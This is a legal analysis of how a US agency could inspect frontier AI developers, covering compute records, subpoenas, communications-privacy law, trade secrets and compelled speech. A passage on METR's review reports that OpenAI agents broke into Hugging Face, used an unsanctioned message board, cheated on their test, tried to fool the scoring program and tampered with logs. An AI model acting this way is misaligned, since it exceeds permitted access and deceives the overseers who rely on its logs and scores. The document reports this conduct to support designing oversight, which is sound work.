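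The developer could produce the signed total and file it with the agency. Legally, that is a report by a regulated company about its own conduct, so the provider never acts as the government's agent. The provider would separately report the chips and dates from its billing system, and the agency could compare the two. This arrangement seems the safest discussed here, but it only measures size. To find out whether a model is dangerous, the agency has to test it, which requires the developer's cooperation or a separate legal power.

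### The running example with rented chips

Suppose the developer rents all 100,000 chips from one cloud provider. The agency could subpoena the provider for the contract, invoices, records of which machines the developer used, and power readings it already keeps for the same four months. If section 705 or another statute supports the demand, the developer would struggle to stop it, because under *Miller* a customer has little say over a supplier's business records. The provider could object that the demand was too broad, especially if it reached other customers.

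These records would show whether the developer had the whole site for 120 days. If it did, it could have completed up to 10^27 operations at peak speed, or about 3.6 × 10^26 at 35% of peak. The lower figure is enough for three runs of 10^26 operations, but the provider's records could not show whether any took place, because the chips might have been serving customers or idle.

A developer that rents compute usually still holds the job logs, so the agency should subpoena them from the developer and check them against the cloud provider's chip-hour figures. Renting helps the agency because the provider has its own reasons to count chip-hours accurately, whereas a developer that owns its data centre writes most of the records an inspector would use. If the provider also runs the scheduler as a service, it may hold the logs too, but they could contain job names and code that the developer can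 claim as its own papers.

Lu's Fourth Amendment objection would apply in full to an order making the provider break into running machines to see what they were doing. The provider may also be unable to comply if the developer holds the encryption keys. The agency should instead ask a court to make the developer decrypt the relevant files. The developer could not refuse on Fifth Amendment grounds, because corporations have no right against self-incrimination.

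Timing is harder to manage when the agency is dealing with both a developer and its cloud provider. Providers commonly promise to tell customers about government demands unless the law forbids it, and section 705 does not expressly authorize the government to forbid it. Providers also wipe rented machines when a contract ends. The agency should therefore send both companies a preservation demand on the same day. It should get a warrant before having the provider copy the developer's encrypted disks, because a court might treat the copying as a seizure even though nobody can read the copy yet.

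## Reading staff and agent communications

Job logs and billing records can show that a developer trained a large model, but they rarely show who approved the training or why nobody declared it. In August 2026, AI Frontiers published a proposal by Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, that would let inspectors look for those answers in the company's messages. Under the proposal, called "Whole-Lab Inspection", inspectors would work inside a frontier developer with read-only access to its internal communications, work logs, code and compute measurements. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security.

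Choussat and Khoja had in mind an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, with inspectors from each country working in the other's laboratories. They prefer human inspectors partly because the technical tools for verifying compute are not ready. They also want inspectors to enforce rules that cannot be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. They expect access to be cheap because, by their account, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of every experiment. To handle the volume of records, inspectors could direct the company's own AI agents, or outside AI systems they trust, to search them and flag possible violations for people to review.

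The engineering may be as simple as claimed, but the proposal names no law that would authorize the access. An AI reader could also flag many innocent messages even with a low error rate. If a developer's 5,000 employees each wrote 40 messages a day and the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would receive 200 innocent messages every day. Whether this monitoring is lawful depends heavily on when inspectors get each message, who holds it, and whose message it is.

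### Live messages

The federal Wiretap Act of 1968, which Congress extended to email and other electronic messages in 1986, makes it a crime to intercept a communication without authority. The ban, in section 2511 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023), carries up to five years in prison. An organisation can also be fined up to $500,000 and sued by the people it listened to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*.

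Most courts hold that a message can be intercepted only while it is in transmission. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), an airline executive used other pilots' names to log in to a private website where a pilot criticised the airline. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that he had not intercepted anything, because the posts were already in storage.

A feed that copies each message as it arrives, however, can be interception under the Wiretap Act. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), a tax officer had secretly set his supervisor's email program to forward her mail to him. He argued that he had only received stored copies, but the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld his conviction under the Act because the messages were copied at about the moment they arrived. An agency that connected its own system to a developer's chat server would be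 doing much the same thing with official approval. Having an AI system read the messages would not avoid the problem, since the Act defines interception as acquiring contents through a device. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit go ahead on the theory that Google's automated scanning of Gmail for advertising was interception.

The Act's most useful exception for an inspector is consent, which lets an official intercept a message if one party to it has agreed beforehand. A developer could make that agreement a condition of using its accounts, and courts often infer consent from a clear notice. But consent covers only the monitoring that the notice describes. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that a saleswoman who knew her employer listened to sales calls had not thereby agreed to let it listen to a personal call about a job interview. A handbook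 that warns staff about security monitoring by the company would hardly cover a permanent feed to a federal agency, so the developer would have to issue a new notice that named the agency and described what it would read.

Another exception lets the operator of a communications service intercept messages in the normal course of business when necessary to run the service or protect the operator's rights or property. It covers a security team looking for an intruder on the company's chat server, but it is a poor fit when a company intercepts messages only because an agency wants them.

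The owner of a computer under attack can also let investigators intercept the trespasser's traffic on that machine. Hugging Face could have tried this when OpenAI's agents broke in, though investigators would have seen only traffic to and from Hugging Face's computers, not the agents' conversations with each other elsewhere. The Act also describes a trespasser as a person, so the government would have had to argue that the trespasser was the company that ran the agents.

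If nobody consents, officials need a wiretap order, which a judge can issue only in a criminal investigation, on probable cause, for up to 30 days at a time. Section 2511 makes these procedures and the foreign intelligence statute the exclusive means of intercepting domestic communications, and a 2008 law adds that Congress can create another route only by expressly authorizing interception. The word "inspect" in section 705 of the Defense Production Act therefore cannot authorize live interception, and neither could a new AI statute that authorized only "access to records and systems".

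### Messages already in storage

The Stored Communications Act, chapter 121 of Title 18 in the U.S. Code (2018), has looser rules, which depend on who holds the message. Section 2702 forbids companies that offer messaging or data-storage services "to the public" from disclosing the contents of customers' messages, with a few exceptions. A developer that runs email and chat only for its own staff does not offer those services to the public, so federal law lets it hand over their messages. The Act's ban on breaking into stored messages also exempts anyone acting with the service operator's permission.

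If the developer refuses, the agency can usually subpoena the messages as business records, under whatever statute supports its inquiry. Federal agencies have long demanded company email this way. Section 2703 leaves some room for argument, because it requires a criminal warrant for messages in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less and does not limit that rule to public services. The Justice Department has read the rule to exclude mail an employee has already opened on the employer's own system. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), however, the Ninth Circuit treated delivered mail that a provider had kept as still in electronic storage. An agency would be wise to address its subpoena to the developer as the owner of business records, not as the operator of a message service.

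Many companies keep their chat on an outside vendor's servers. An agency that wants those messages should first demand that the developer export them through its administrator's account. The Stored Communications Act still allows a subpoena to the vendor for some messages older than 180 days if the customer gets notice, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large providers have insisted on one since. A regulator that suspects no crime cannot get a criminal warrant. Asking the vendor to export the messages is riskier than asking the developer, even if the developer agrees. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that a pager company had broken the law by giving a California city the text of an officer's messages, although the city paid for the account.

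The agency can still use the vendor to protect the evidence. Under section 2703(f), a provider must preserve the records it holds for 90 days at the government's request, and for another 90 if asked again. With an administrative subpoena, the agency can get subscribers' names, session times and payment details from the vendor. To get records of who wrote to whom, it needs a warrant, the customer's consent, or a court order based on specific facts that connect the records to a criminal investigation. A provider may also hand over messages voluntarily if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury, but an undeclared training run is not in itself such an emergency.

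Staff also discuss work on their own phones. Since *Riley v. California* (2014), police have generally needed a warrant to search even an arrested person's phone. An agency can instead subpoena the employee for work messages. The employee, unlike the company, can refuse to incriminate herself, but under *Braswell v. United States* (1988) a person who holds company records on the company's behalf must still produce them. Lawyers could dispute at length whether a group chat among five engineers is a company record. The messaging service may also have little to hand over. When a grand jury subpoenaed the encrypted messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net.

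### State consent laws

About a dozen states require the consent of everyone in a conversation, while federal law requires only one person's consent. California matters most, because several frontier developers are based there with much of their staff. Section 631 of its Penal Code forbids reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties, and section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without it. Each violation can bring a fine of $2,500 and a jail term, and anyone whose words were read or recorded can sue for $5,000 per violation. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied this law to a brokerage office in Georgia that recorded its telephone calls with Californian clients.

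A company notice can cover conversations among employees, since each of them has seen it. But a contractor, job applicant or customer who joins the thread has not agreed to the monitoring. A live feed from a Californian developer would need either to exclude every conversation with an outsider or to include a warning on each one. Section 632 also applies to meetings, including video calls that inspectors might want recorded. Neither section prevents the developer from producing old email, because nobody reads it in transit.

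States cannot punish federal officers for doing what a valid federal statute authorizes. Congress could protect the developer's employees too by expressly overriding state consent laws for inspections. But that could help bring monitoring by those employees under the Fourth Amendment. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to drug tests by private railroads, partly because federal rules had overridden state laws on the same subject.

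### When a company's monitoring becomes a government search

Congress could order developers to monitor their own staff and report what they find, instead of having officials intercept communications. A private company's search normally raises no Fourth Amendment question, but *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) limits that rule. In response to a series of accidents involving alcohol and drugs, federal rules required railways to test crews after serious crashes and permitted them to give breath and urine tests to workers who broke certain safety rules. The government argued that the optional tests were private searches.

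The Supreme Court disagreed. The regulations overrode conflicting state laws and union contracts, and barred railways from bargaining away their power to test. Workers who refused a test had to leave safety-sensitive duties. The government had also reserved a right to receive some of the samples and results. The Court found this enough government encouragement and participation to bring the tests under the Fourth Amendment, although no official had ordered any particular one.

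A developer that already records its engineers' screens for its own purposes is making a private search, and a later agency subpoena for some of the recordings does not change that. A law that required developers to scan staff messages for safety violations would clearly be compulsion. A law that only permitted the scans would come close to *Skinner* if it also overrode California's consent rules and guaranteed the agency a copy of the results. Removing every obstacle to private monitoring may therefore turn it into a government search.

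That would not make it unlawful. The Court upheld the railway tests by seven votes to two, without requiring warrants or individual suspicion. It reasoned that a momentary lapse by a train driver could kill people, that alcohol leaves the blood within hours, and that the tests followed a fixed routine and revealed little beyond the presence of drugs or alcohol. The government could make part of the same argument about staff who control dangerous models. But an engineer's messages reveal her health, her friendships and her opinion of her manager, and a rule requiring the company to keep them would prevent their loss. A rule that made developers check automatically whether anyone had started a large computing job without recorded approval would be much closer to the railway tests than a rule that made them read all staff messages.

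Employees often can't claim privacy in company accounts against their employer, but *Mancusi v. DeForte* (1968) suggests that they may be able to claim it against the government. State officials had taken papers without a warrant from an office that a union official shared with colleagues. The Supreme Court held that he could object because he could expect only his colleagues and their guests to go through the papers.

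### Agents' messages, reasoning text and customers' prompts

AI agents now produce many of the messages inside a frontier developer. Congress wrote both communications statutes before such agents existed, but the definition of an electronic communication is broad enough to include their messages. It covers "any transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence" over a system that affects interstate commerce, and it does not mention a human sender or recipient.

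Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, a 2026 post on Stanford's website, applies the statutes to people who use chatbots. Pfefferkorn notes that for more than 20 years courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a machine answers, and have counted search queries and completed forms as contents. By the same reasoning, a user's prompt and the model's reply are contents, AI companies are covered providers, and the government needs a warrant. Investigators seem to share this view. A Homeland Security Investigations agent relied on the Stored Communications Act when he sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records, though Pfefferkorn allows that he may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. The FBI also used a warrant, which remains sealed, to obtain a suspect's prompts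 from xAI.

Her reading seems right, and the Supreme Court's comparison in *Chatrie* of phone location records with emails and documents strengthens the constitutional argument for it. Under this reading, a developer that sells a chatbot to the public is a public provider for its customers' messages, so it could not voluntarily let federal inspectors read those messages or even give the inspectors customers' account records. Whole-lab inspection with read-only access to every log in the company would expose both. The inspectors' permissions would have to exclude customer data, or Congress would have to amend the Act.

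Prompts that employees type into an internal model differ legally from prompts typed into a public service. If an engineer asks the company's in-house assistant why a training job keeps crashing, she is using a system that the developer does not offer to the public, and her question is a company record, like an email to a colleague. An agency looking for an undeclared training run might learn more from these questions than from staff chat, because engineers describe technical problems to an assistant in detail.

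No appeals court appears to have ruled on messages that one AI agent sends to another. An agent cannot consent or sue, since the statutes give those rights to people and organisations, so the party to the message is most naturally whoever runs the agent. A developer can therefore consent on behalf of the agents it runs for itself, and the agency can subpoena what those agents wrote. If a customer runs agents on the developer's service, their messages should be treated like that customer's prompts. If the developer's agent emails an outsider, the developer's consent to live monitoring is enough under federal law, but California law may also require the outsider's consent.

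It is less clear whether the law protects reasoning text, which a model generates before it answers, as a communication. A developer that never sends this text to anyone has arguably made no "transfer", and a court could treat it as an internal file. But the Wiretap Act defines the contents of a communication to include any information about its substance, and reasoning about a customer's prompt usually repeats the prompt. Giving such text the same protection as the prompt would be safer. In runs without customers, such as safety tests or training jobs, reasoning text is a business record, and probably the most useful one for understanding what an agent was trying to do.

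The best example of outsiders reading such material is METR's review, at OpenAI's invitation, of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to the report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Even if all three investigators had worked on all six days, each would have had to read almost 4,000 items a day to cover everything. The report states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

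Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, reported in a summary under the same title that the agents found a universal way to cheat on their test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. No measurement of chips or power could have revealed this behavior. But OpenAI decided which week in July was within the scope of the incident, and it could have declined to invite anyone. The tampering also counts against the suggestion that inspectors use a company's own agents to search its records. Inspectors need their own reading system and a copy of the logs that the company's agents cannot alter.

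### How banks and brokers do it

Financial regulators read a great deal of internal material without intercepting anything. Federal law lets national bank examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Examiners inspect most banks every 12 to 18 months and keep permanent teams at the largest. They work from stored records and interviews, so the Wiretap Act does not apply. Banks seldom refuse because they need a charter to operate and would struggle to keep depositors without federal insurance.

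Customers' records could have been an obstacle to bank examinations, as prompts are to inspections of AI developers. When Congress restricted officials' access to bank customers' records in 1978, it exempted supervisors carrying out examinations, and an AI statute could make a similar exception to the Stored Communications Act. The phrase "all the affairs" would be harder to use in an AI statute. Bankers accept its breadth as part of working in a licensed trade that has been under federal examination for more than a century. A developer without a licence would have good grounds to argue in court that access to all its affairs goes beyond what is relevant to the safety of its models.

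Brokers face a narrower rule that is better suited to messages. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a brokerage firm to keep the communications it sends and receives about its "business as such", including internal ones, for three years, and can examine them. The duty depends on what a message is about, so it covers a trader's business texts on a private phone. Firms usually comply by banning work messages on unapproved apps.

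Firms have paid large penalties for failing to keep messages. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid the SEC $125 million after admitting that employees, including supervisors, had discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email without keeping copies. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms for similar failures. The SEC did not have to prove that any missing message concealed fraud, because failing to keep the messages was itself a violation.

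An AI statute could require a frontier developer to keep messages about the training, testing and security of its largest models, including messages between agents, for a similar period. Officials could read them only after serving a demand that a judge could review, and using disappearing messages to hide a run would itself be an offence. The duty would also weaken an employee's claim to withhold work messages on her own phone, since in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948) the Supreme Court refused to extend the privilege against self-incrimination to business records that a valid regulation requires. The SEC's rule makes firms use storage that nobody can rewrite or that logs every change, and the Hugging Face agents' behaviour is a strong reason to copy that requirement.

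The industry body FINRA goes further and requires firms to review samples of employees' messages. An AI statute that imposed such a duty would raise the *Skinner* problem again, but a duty only to keep records probably would not. People who know that their employer keeps every message say less in writing, so inspectors would still need private interviews.

### Lawyers and union organisers

Attorney-client privilege protects some messages from inspectors, whichever legal route they use. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the tax authorities could not obtain employees' confidential answers to a company lawyer's questions about illegal payments. The privilege would also cover an engineer's email asking the developer's counsel whether a training run had to be declared. It would not cover the underlying facts, so the agency could still ask the engineer under oath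 how large the run was.

A company that answers a subpoena has time to remove privileged messages and list them for a judge, but it can't do this when an agency has read-only access to its live systems. The agency could appoint separate staff to filter the material, but in 2019 the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, stopped a government filter team from sorting through a Baltimore law firm's seized email, partly because that job belonged to a judge. In most of the country, a developer that voluntarily shows privileged messages to one agency also loses the privilege against everyone else, including customers who sue. In 2006 Congress fixed this problem for banks by providing that material given to a federal banking agency during supervision stays privileged against others. Without a similar clause for AI developers, a careful general counsel would oppose whole-lab inspection even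 if the company had nothing to hide.

Union organising needs protection too. The National Labor Relations Act forbids private employers to spy on employees who are organising, and it also protects non-union workers who protest together about their conditions. A law that made a developer search staff messages for dissent over safety would show managers who was complaining and what they had signed. The Act does not treat the federal government as an employer, but the First Amendment limits what inspectors can demand. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped a state from forcing a civil rights group to name its members, because exposure would deter people from joining. An agency should search by project name and date, exclude channels that staff use for organising, and keep its search terms and results from managers who could use them against an employee.

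### The messages in the running example

The agency wants to know what staff and agents wrote about a suspected run over four months. Neither section 705 nor the Federal Trade Commission's powers clearly support a subpoena for messages. The table shows what the agency could read if it had a statute that did.

| Messages | Can the agency read them? | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Staff email and chat on company accounts | Yes, if stored | Subpoena to the developer, limited to named employees, dates and the run |
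| The same messages on an outside vendor's servers | Yes, through the developer | Subpoena to the developer; preservation request to the vendor |
| Messages between the developer's own agents, and their reasoning text | Yes, and most easily | Subpoena to the developer |
| Employees' questions to an internal AI assistant | Yes | Subpoena to the developer |
| Work messages on personal phones | Partly | Subpoena to the employee; a warrant to search the phone |
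| Confidential exchanges with company lawyers | No, with narrow exceptions such as advice sought to commit a crime | None |
| Customers' prompts and the replies | Not for this inquiry | Criminal warrant |
| Messages not yet written, through a live feed | No | Wiretap order in a felony case, or a foreign intelligence order |

The agency should begin with the agents' messages, which raise few privacy objections. If agents launched or supervised the run, their logs may record its size, its purpose and the name of the person who ordered it. The agency can use that name to write a narrow subpoena for staff messages. Once it lawfully holds those messages, it can use its own AI system to search them, since reading a stored copy is not interception.

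If the run is still under way, the agency will want later messages too. It can serve a new subpoena every few weeks, but it should not serve them so often that it is collecting messages in near real time. In *Facebook v. State* (2023), New Jersey prosecutors tried to use an ordinary warrant to make the company hand over a suspect's new messages every 15 minutes for a month. The state's highest court held that they needed a wiretap order.

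### Why section 702 is not an inspection power

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the federal power best known for making American technology companies hand over messages, does not allow intelligence agencies to target an American developer or its staff in the United States. It let agencies collect the communications of foreigners whom they reasonably believed to be abroad, without a court order for each target, but barred them from targeting a foreigner in order to reach someone inside the country. The agencies choose targets by identifiers such as an email address, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. A developer could receive a directive as a service provider, for instance for the prompts of a foreign target who uses its chatbot, but this would reveal information about its training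 runs only by accident.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force last until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of warrantless searches, dates the surveillance court's latest approval to 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. In 2008 the same court made Yahoo comply with a directive after an earlier statute had lapsed. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden and others are holding out for reforms such as a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence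 bill.

If Congress does nothing, once the existing orders expire the government will generally need a court order for each target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An agency could meet that test if an engineer were passing model weights to a foreign government, but a developer's failure to declare a training run would fall far short. In June, two Republican committee chairmen urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to replace the lapsed power. Any such order that reached domestic messages would conflict with the exclusive-means clause in section 2511, which would put the President in the weakest of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power.

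## Protecting what inspectors collect

A developer that can no longer stop an inspection can still object to what the government does with the results. A rival would learn from the developer's job logs how fast its research is moving, and with a copy of its model weights would have the product itself. The developer can claim that the government has taken its trade secrets, forced it to speak, or made its staff incriminate themselves. Congress can address most of these claims in advance by writing the right clauses into the inspection statute.

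### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), in which Monsanto objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's use and publication of data it had submitted to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court looked at what Congress had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Before 1972 Congress had promised nothing, so the company could not reasonably expect secrecy. From 1972 to 1978 companies could mark data as trade secrets, which the agency could not disclose, so publishing that data could be a taking. In 1978 Congress openly allowed publication of health and safety data, so a company that submitted data on those terms in return for the right to sell its pesticide had no claim.

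A developer normally cannot block an inspection by proving a taking, because the usual remedy is money rather than an order stopping the government. It also loses little if officials keep its logs confidential, because a trade secret loses protection when it is disclosed to people who have no duty to guard it.

Publication is harder for the government to defend. Monsanto gave up its data in exchange for a registration, but a developer needs no federal licence to train a model and so gets nothing in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit that growers could be made to exchange for part of their crop. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredient list, which it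 could then publish.

The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) is more favourable to publication. Oregon makes drug companies report the reasons for large price increases, and the state may publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. The court held that a company that chooses to sell drugs in Oregon accepts the risk of publication, much as Monsanto did after 1978. But the court relied on the drug industry's long history of regulation, which frontier AI lacks. The drug companies also challenged the whole law, so they had to show that every possible disclosure would be a taking. A developer that sued over one published log would have less to prove.

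A disclosure law is most open to a takings claim when it covers information that a company created before the law existed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made such a claim against AB 2013, a 2024 California law that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the claim is stronger because the law covers models released since January 2022. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own only in general terms, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries.

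In the example, the agency wants four months of logs that the developer may have written before Congress passed any inspection law. The statute should keep such records confidential and list the facts the agency may publish about later runs, such as total compute. It should also make the developer explain each trade secret it claims, as Oregon's experience shows. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports there, and the state had never published any of the information those claims covered.

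### The Trade Secrets Act and public records requests

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine, and removal from office. But Congress can authorise disclosure in another statute, and the Supreme Court warned in *Monsanto* that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Court held that companies cannot sue under the Act, though they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. The Act also excludes most contractors, so it may not cover outside experts an agency hires to examine models. An inspection statute should extend the duty of confidentiality and the penalties to them.

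Journalists and rivals can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential, so a careful agency would give one in writing.

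A developer's logs should easily qualify for the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information, but the agency's own findings may not. An inspector's conclusion that a model can break into a power company's network did not come from the developer, so the exemption may protect it only where it reveals something the developer supplied. Congress can protect such findings under Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute requires an agency to withhold. Statutes enacted since 2009 must cite that exemption by section number to qualify. The Act already exempts bank examination reports, including what examiners write as well as what banks submit. An AI statute could copy that scope but should let the agency publish a warning when people are in danger, since withholding every finding would also hide an agency's failure to act on one.

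### Confidential reports and compelled speech

A subpoena for job logs raises little First Amendment difficulty because the developer only hands over existing records. A requirement to write reports can be compelled speech, and courts review it more strictly the further the required statements go beyond plain facts.

The *Zauderer* standard is the easiest for the government to meet. In that 1985 case, the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" terms to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. The statement was factual, uncontroversial and about his own services. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), where California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. That notice concerned the state's services and a controversial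 subject. The *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech is stricter than *Zauderer* but more lenient than strict scrutiny. It requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

Courts have distinguished confidential reports to a regulator from statements that companies must make to the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule making investment managers report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, considering only the disclosure to the agency. Four years later the same court struck down a requirement that manufacturers say on their websites that certain products had not been found to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that paid for war in central Africa. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction in the Oregon case, remarking that tax returns, accident reports and thousands of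 other filings would otherwise need elaborate constitutional defences.

Confidentiality does not exempt a demand for opinions from strict scrutiny, however. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) and *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to reports that companies had to give the state. *X Corp.* concerned how social media companies define hate speech, and *NetChoice* concerned a law that made online businesses judge whether their services might harm children.

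A climate case from November 2026 shows which questions a court might allow in an AI report. California requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. A divided Ninth Circuit let the state demand figures for a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The court found that the state probably could not demand figures for suppliers' and customers' emissions, or make companies predict the financial risks of climate change. By analogy, a rule requiring a developer to report its own chips and chip-hours should be safe, unlike one requiring it to forecast whether its next model could cause a catastrophe. A statute can avoid much of this problem by requiring test results, such as how many of twenty hacking tasks a model completed, and leaving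 the agency to judge what they mean.

The developer still has one good argument against compute reports, that a report on a model trained only for internal use may not be commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit treated drug prices and emissions as commercial speech because they inform buyers or investors, but an internal model has no buyers. If courts presume that every compelled report needs strict scrutiny unless it is commercial speech, a report on an internal training run could face a harder test than a soft drink label. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit preferred to reserve strict scrutiny for reports that make companies express political or ideological views, but it did not need to decide because it would have upheld Oregon's law either way. Judge Bea, dissenting in part, would have struck down the duty to explain price increases.

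xAI's lawsuit may produce the first appellate ruling on an AI disclosure law. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that Judge Bernal chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought consumers could use the summaries to judge a model's quality, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win with fuller evidence. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

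The Supreme Court could unsettle all of this. The drug companies have asked it to review the Oregon ruling, both on speech and on whether companies in highly regulated industries lack any reasonable expectation of keeping trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*. The docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026) lists a brief from xAI. In June the Court asked for the federal government's views (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

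Speech law and takings law favor opposite approaches to disclosure. Courts prefer that the state publish information itself rather than force a company to speak, but publication by the state destroys a trade secret. Sokhansanj describes one compromise in California's SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps those secrets out of the state's own public reports. A federal statute could also require developers to give the agency an unredacted version, so that redactions never hide anything from inspectors.

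### What companies and employees can refuse to say

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, reasoning that a state that charters a company may check whether the company has broken the law. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a developer also cannot avoid written questions by assigning them to an executive who would incriminate himself by answering. It must appoint someone who can answer without that risk.

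When an employee must hand over company records that incriminate her under *Braswell*, prosecutors may not tell a jury that she produced them. They may still use the documents' contents, and a jury may infer that an executive knew about papers in his own files.

Employees have more protection in interviews. An engineer who concealed the run can refuse to answer an inspector's questions if her answers could help convict her. But the developer may threaten to dismiss anyone who will not cooperate. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), police officers had to choose between answering investigators and losing their jobs, and the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use their answers. A private employer can usually make the same threat without constitutional consequences, unless the government is behind it. In 2006 a federal judge in New York suppressed statements by former employees of the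 accounting firm KPMG because prosecutors had pressed the firm to make them talk.

An inspection statute should forbid the agency to ask a developer to dismiss an employee who claims the privilege against self-incrimination. When the agency needs her answers, it can use the federal immunity law, which lets it compel testimony with the Attorney General's approval. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony or anything derived from it against her, except for perjury and similar offences. Immunity helps the regulator find out what happened, but it makes prosecuting her harder, because prosecutors must later prove that all their evidence came from elsewhere.

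### Copies that thieves could take

Copying model weights into a government system creates a second place to steal them from. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Federal systems have a poor security record. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses the centre that tests AI models for the government.

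Safety findings can be as dangerous as model weights and are much smaller. A page that explains how to get around a model's safeguards is useful to anyone who reads it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports but withholds details of plant security. An AI agency could likewise report that a developer had failed a test without describing the method that broke the safeguard.

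The agency can avoid most of the risk by examining sensitive material on the developer's premises. Courts often use this arrangement for source code in software cases, where the other side's experts read the code on a computer with no network connection and may print only a few pages. Inspectors could bring their own reading software, run their tests inside the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose, and leave with only their notes and results.

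On-site review also reduces exposure to public records requests. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that medical data held by a private research group were not agency records, although the government had paid for the research and had a right to obtain the data. By the same reasoning, model weights that never leave the developer's building should not be subject to these requests, though the inspectors' notes would be.

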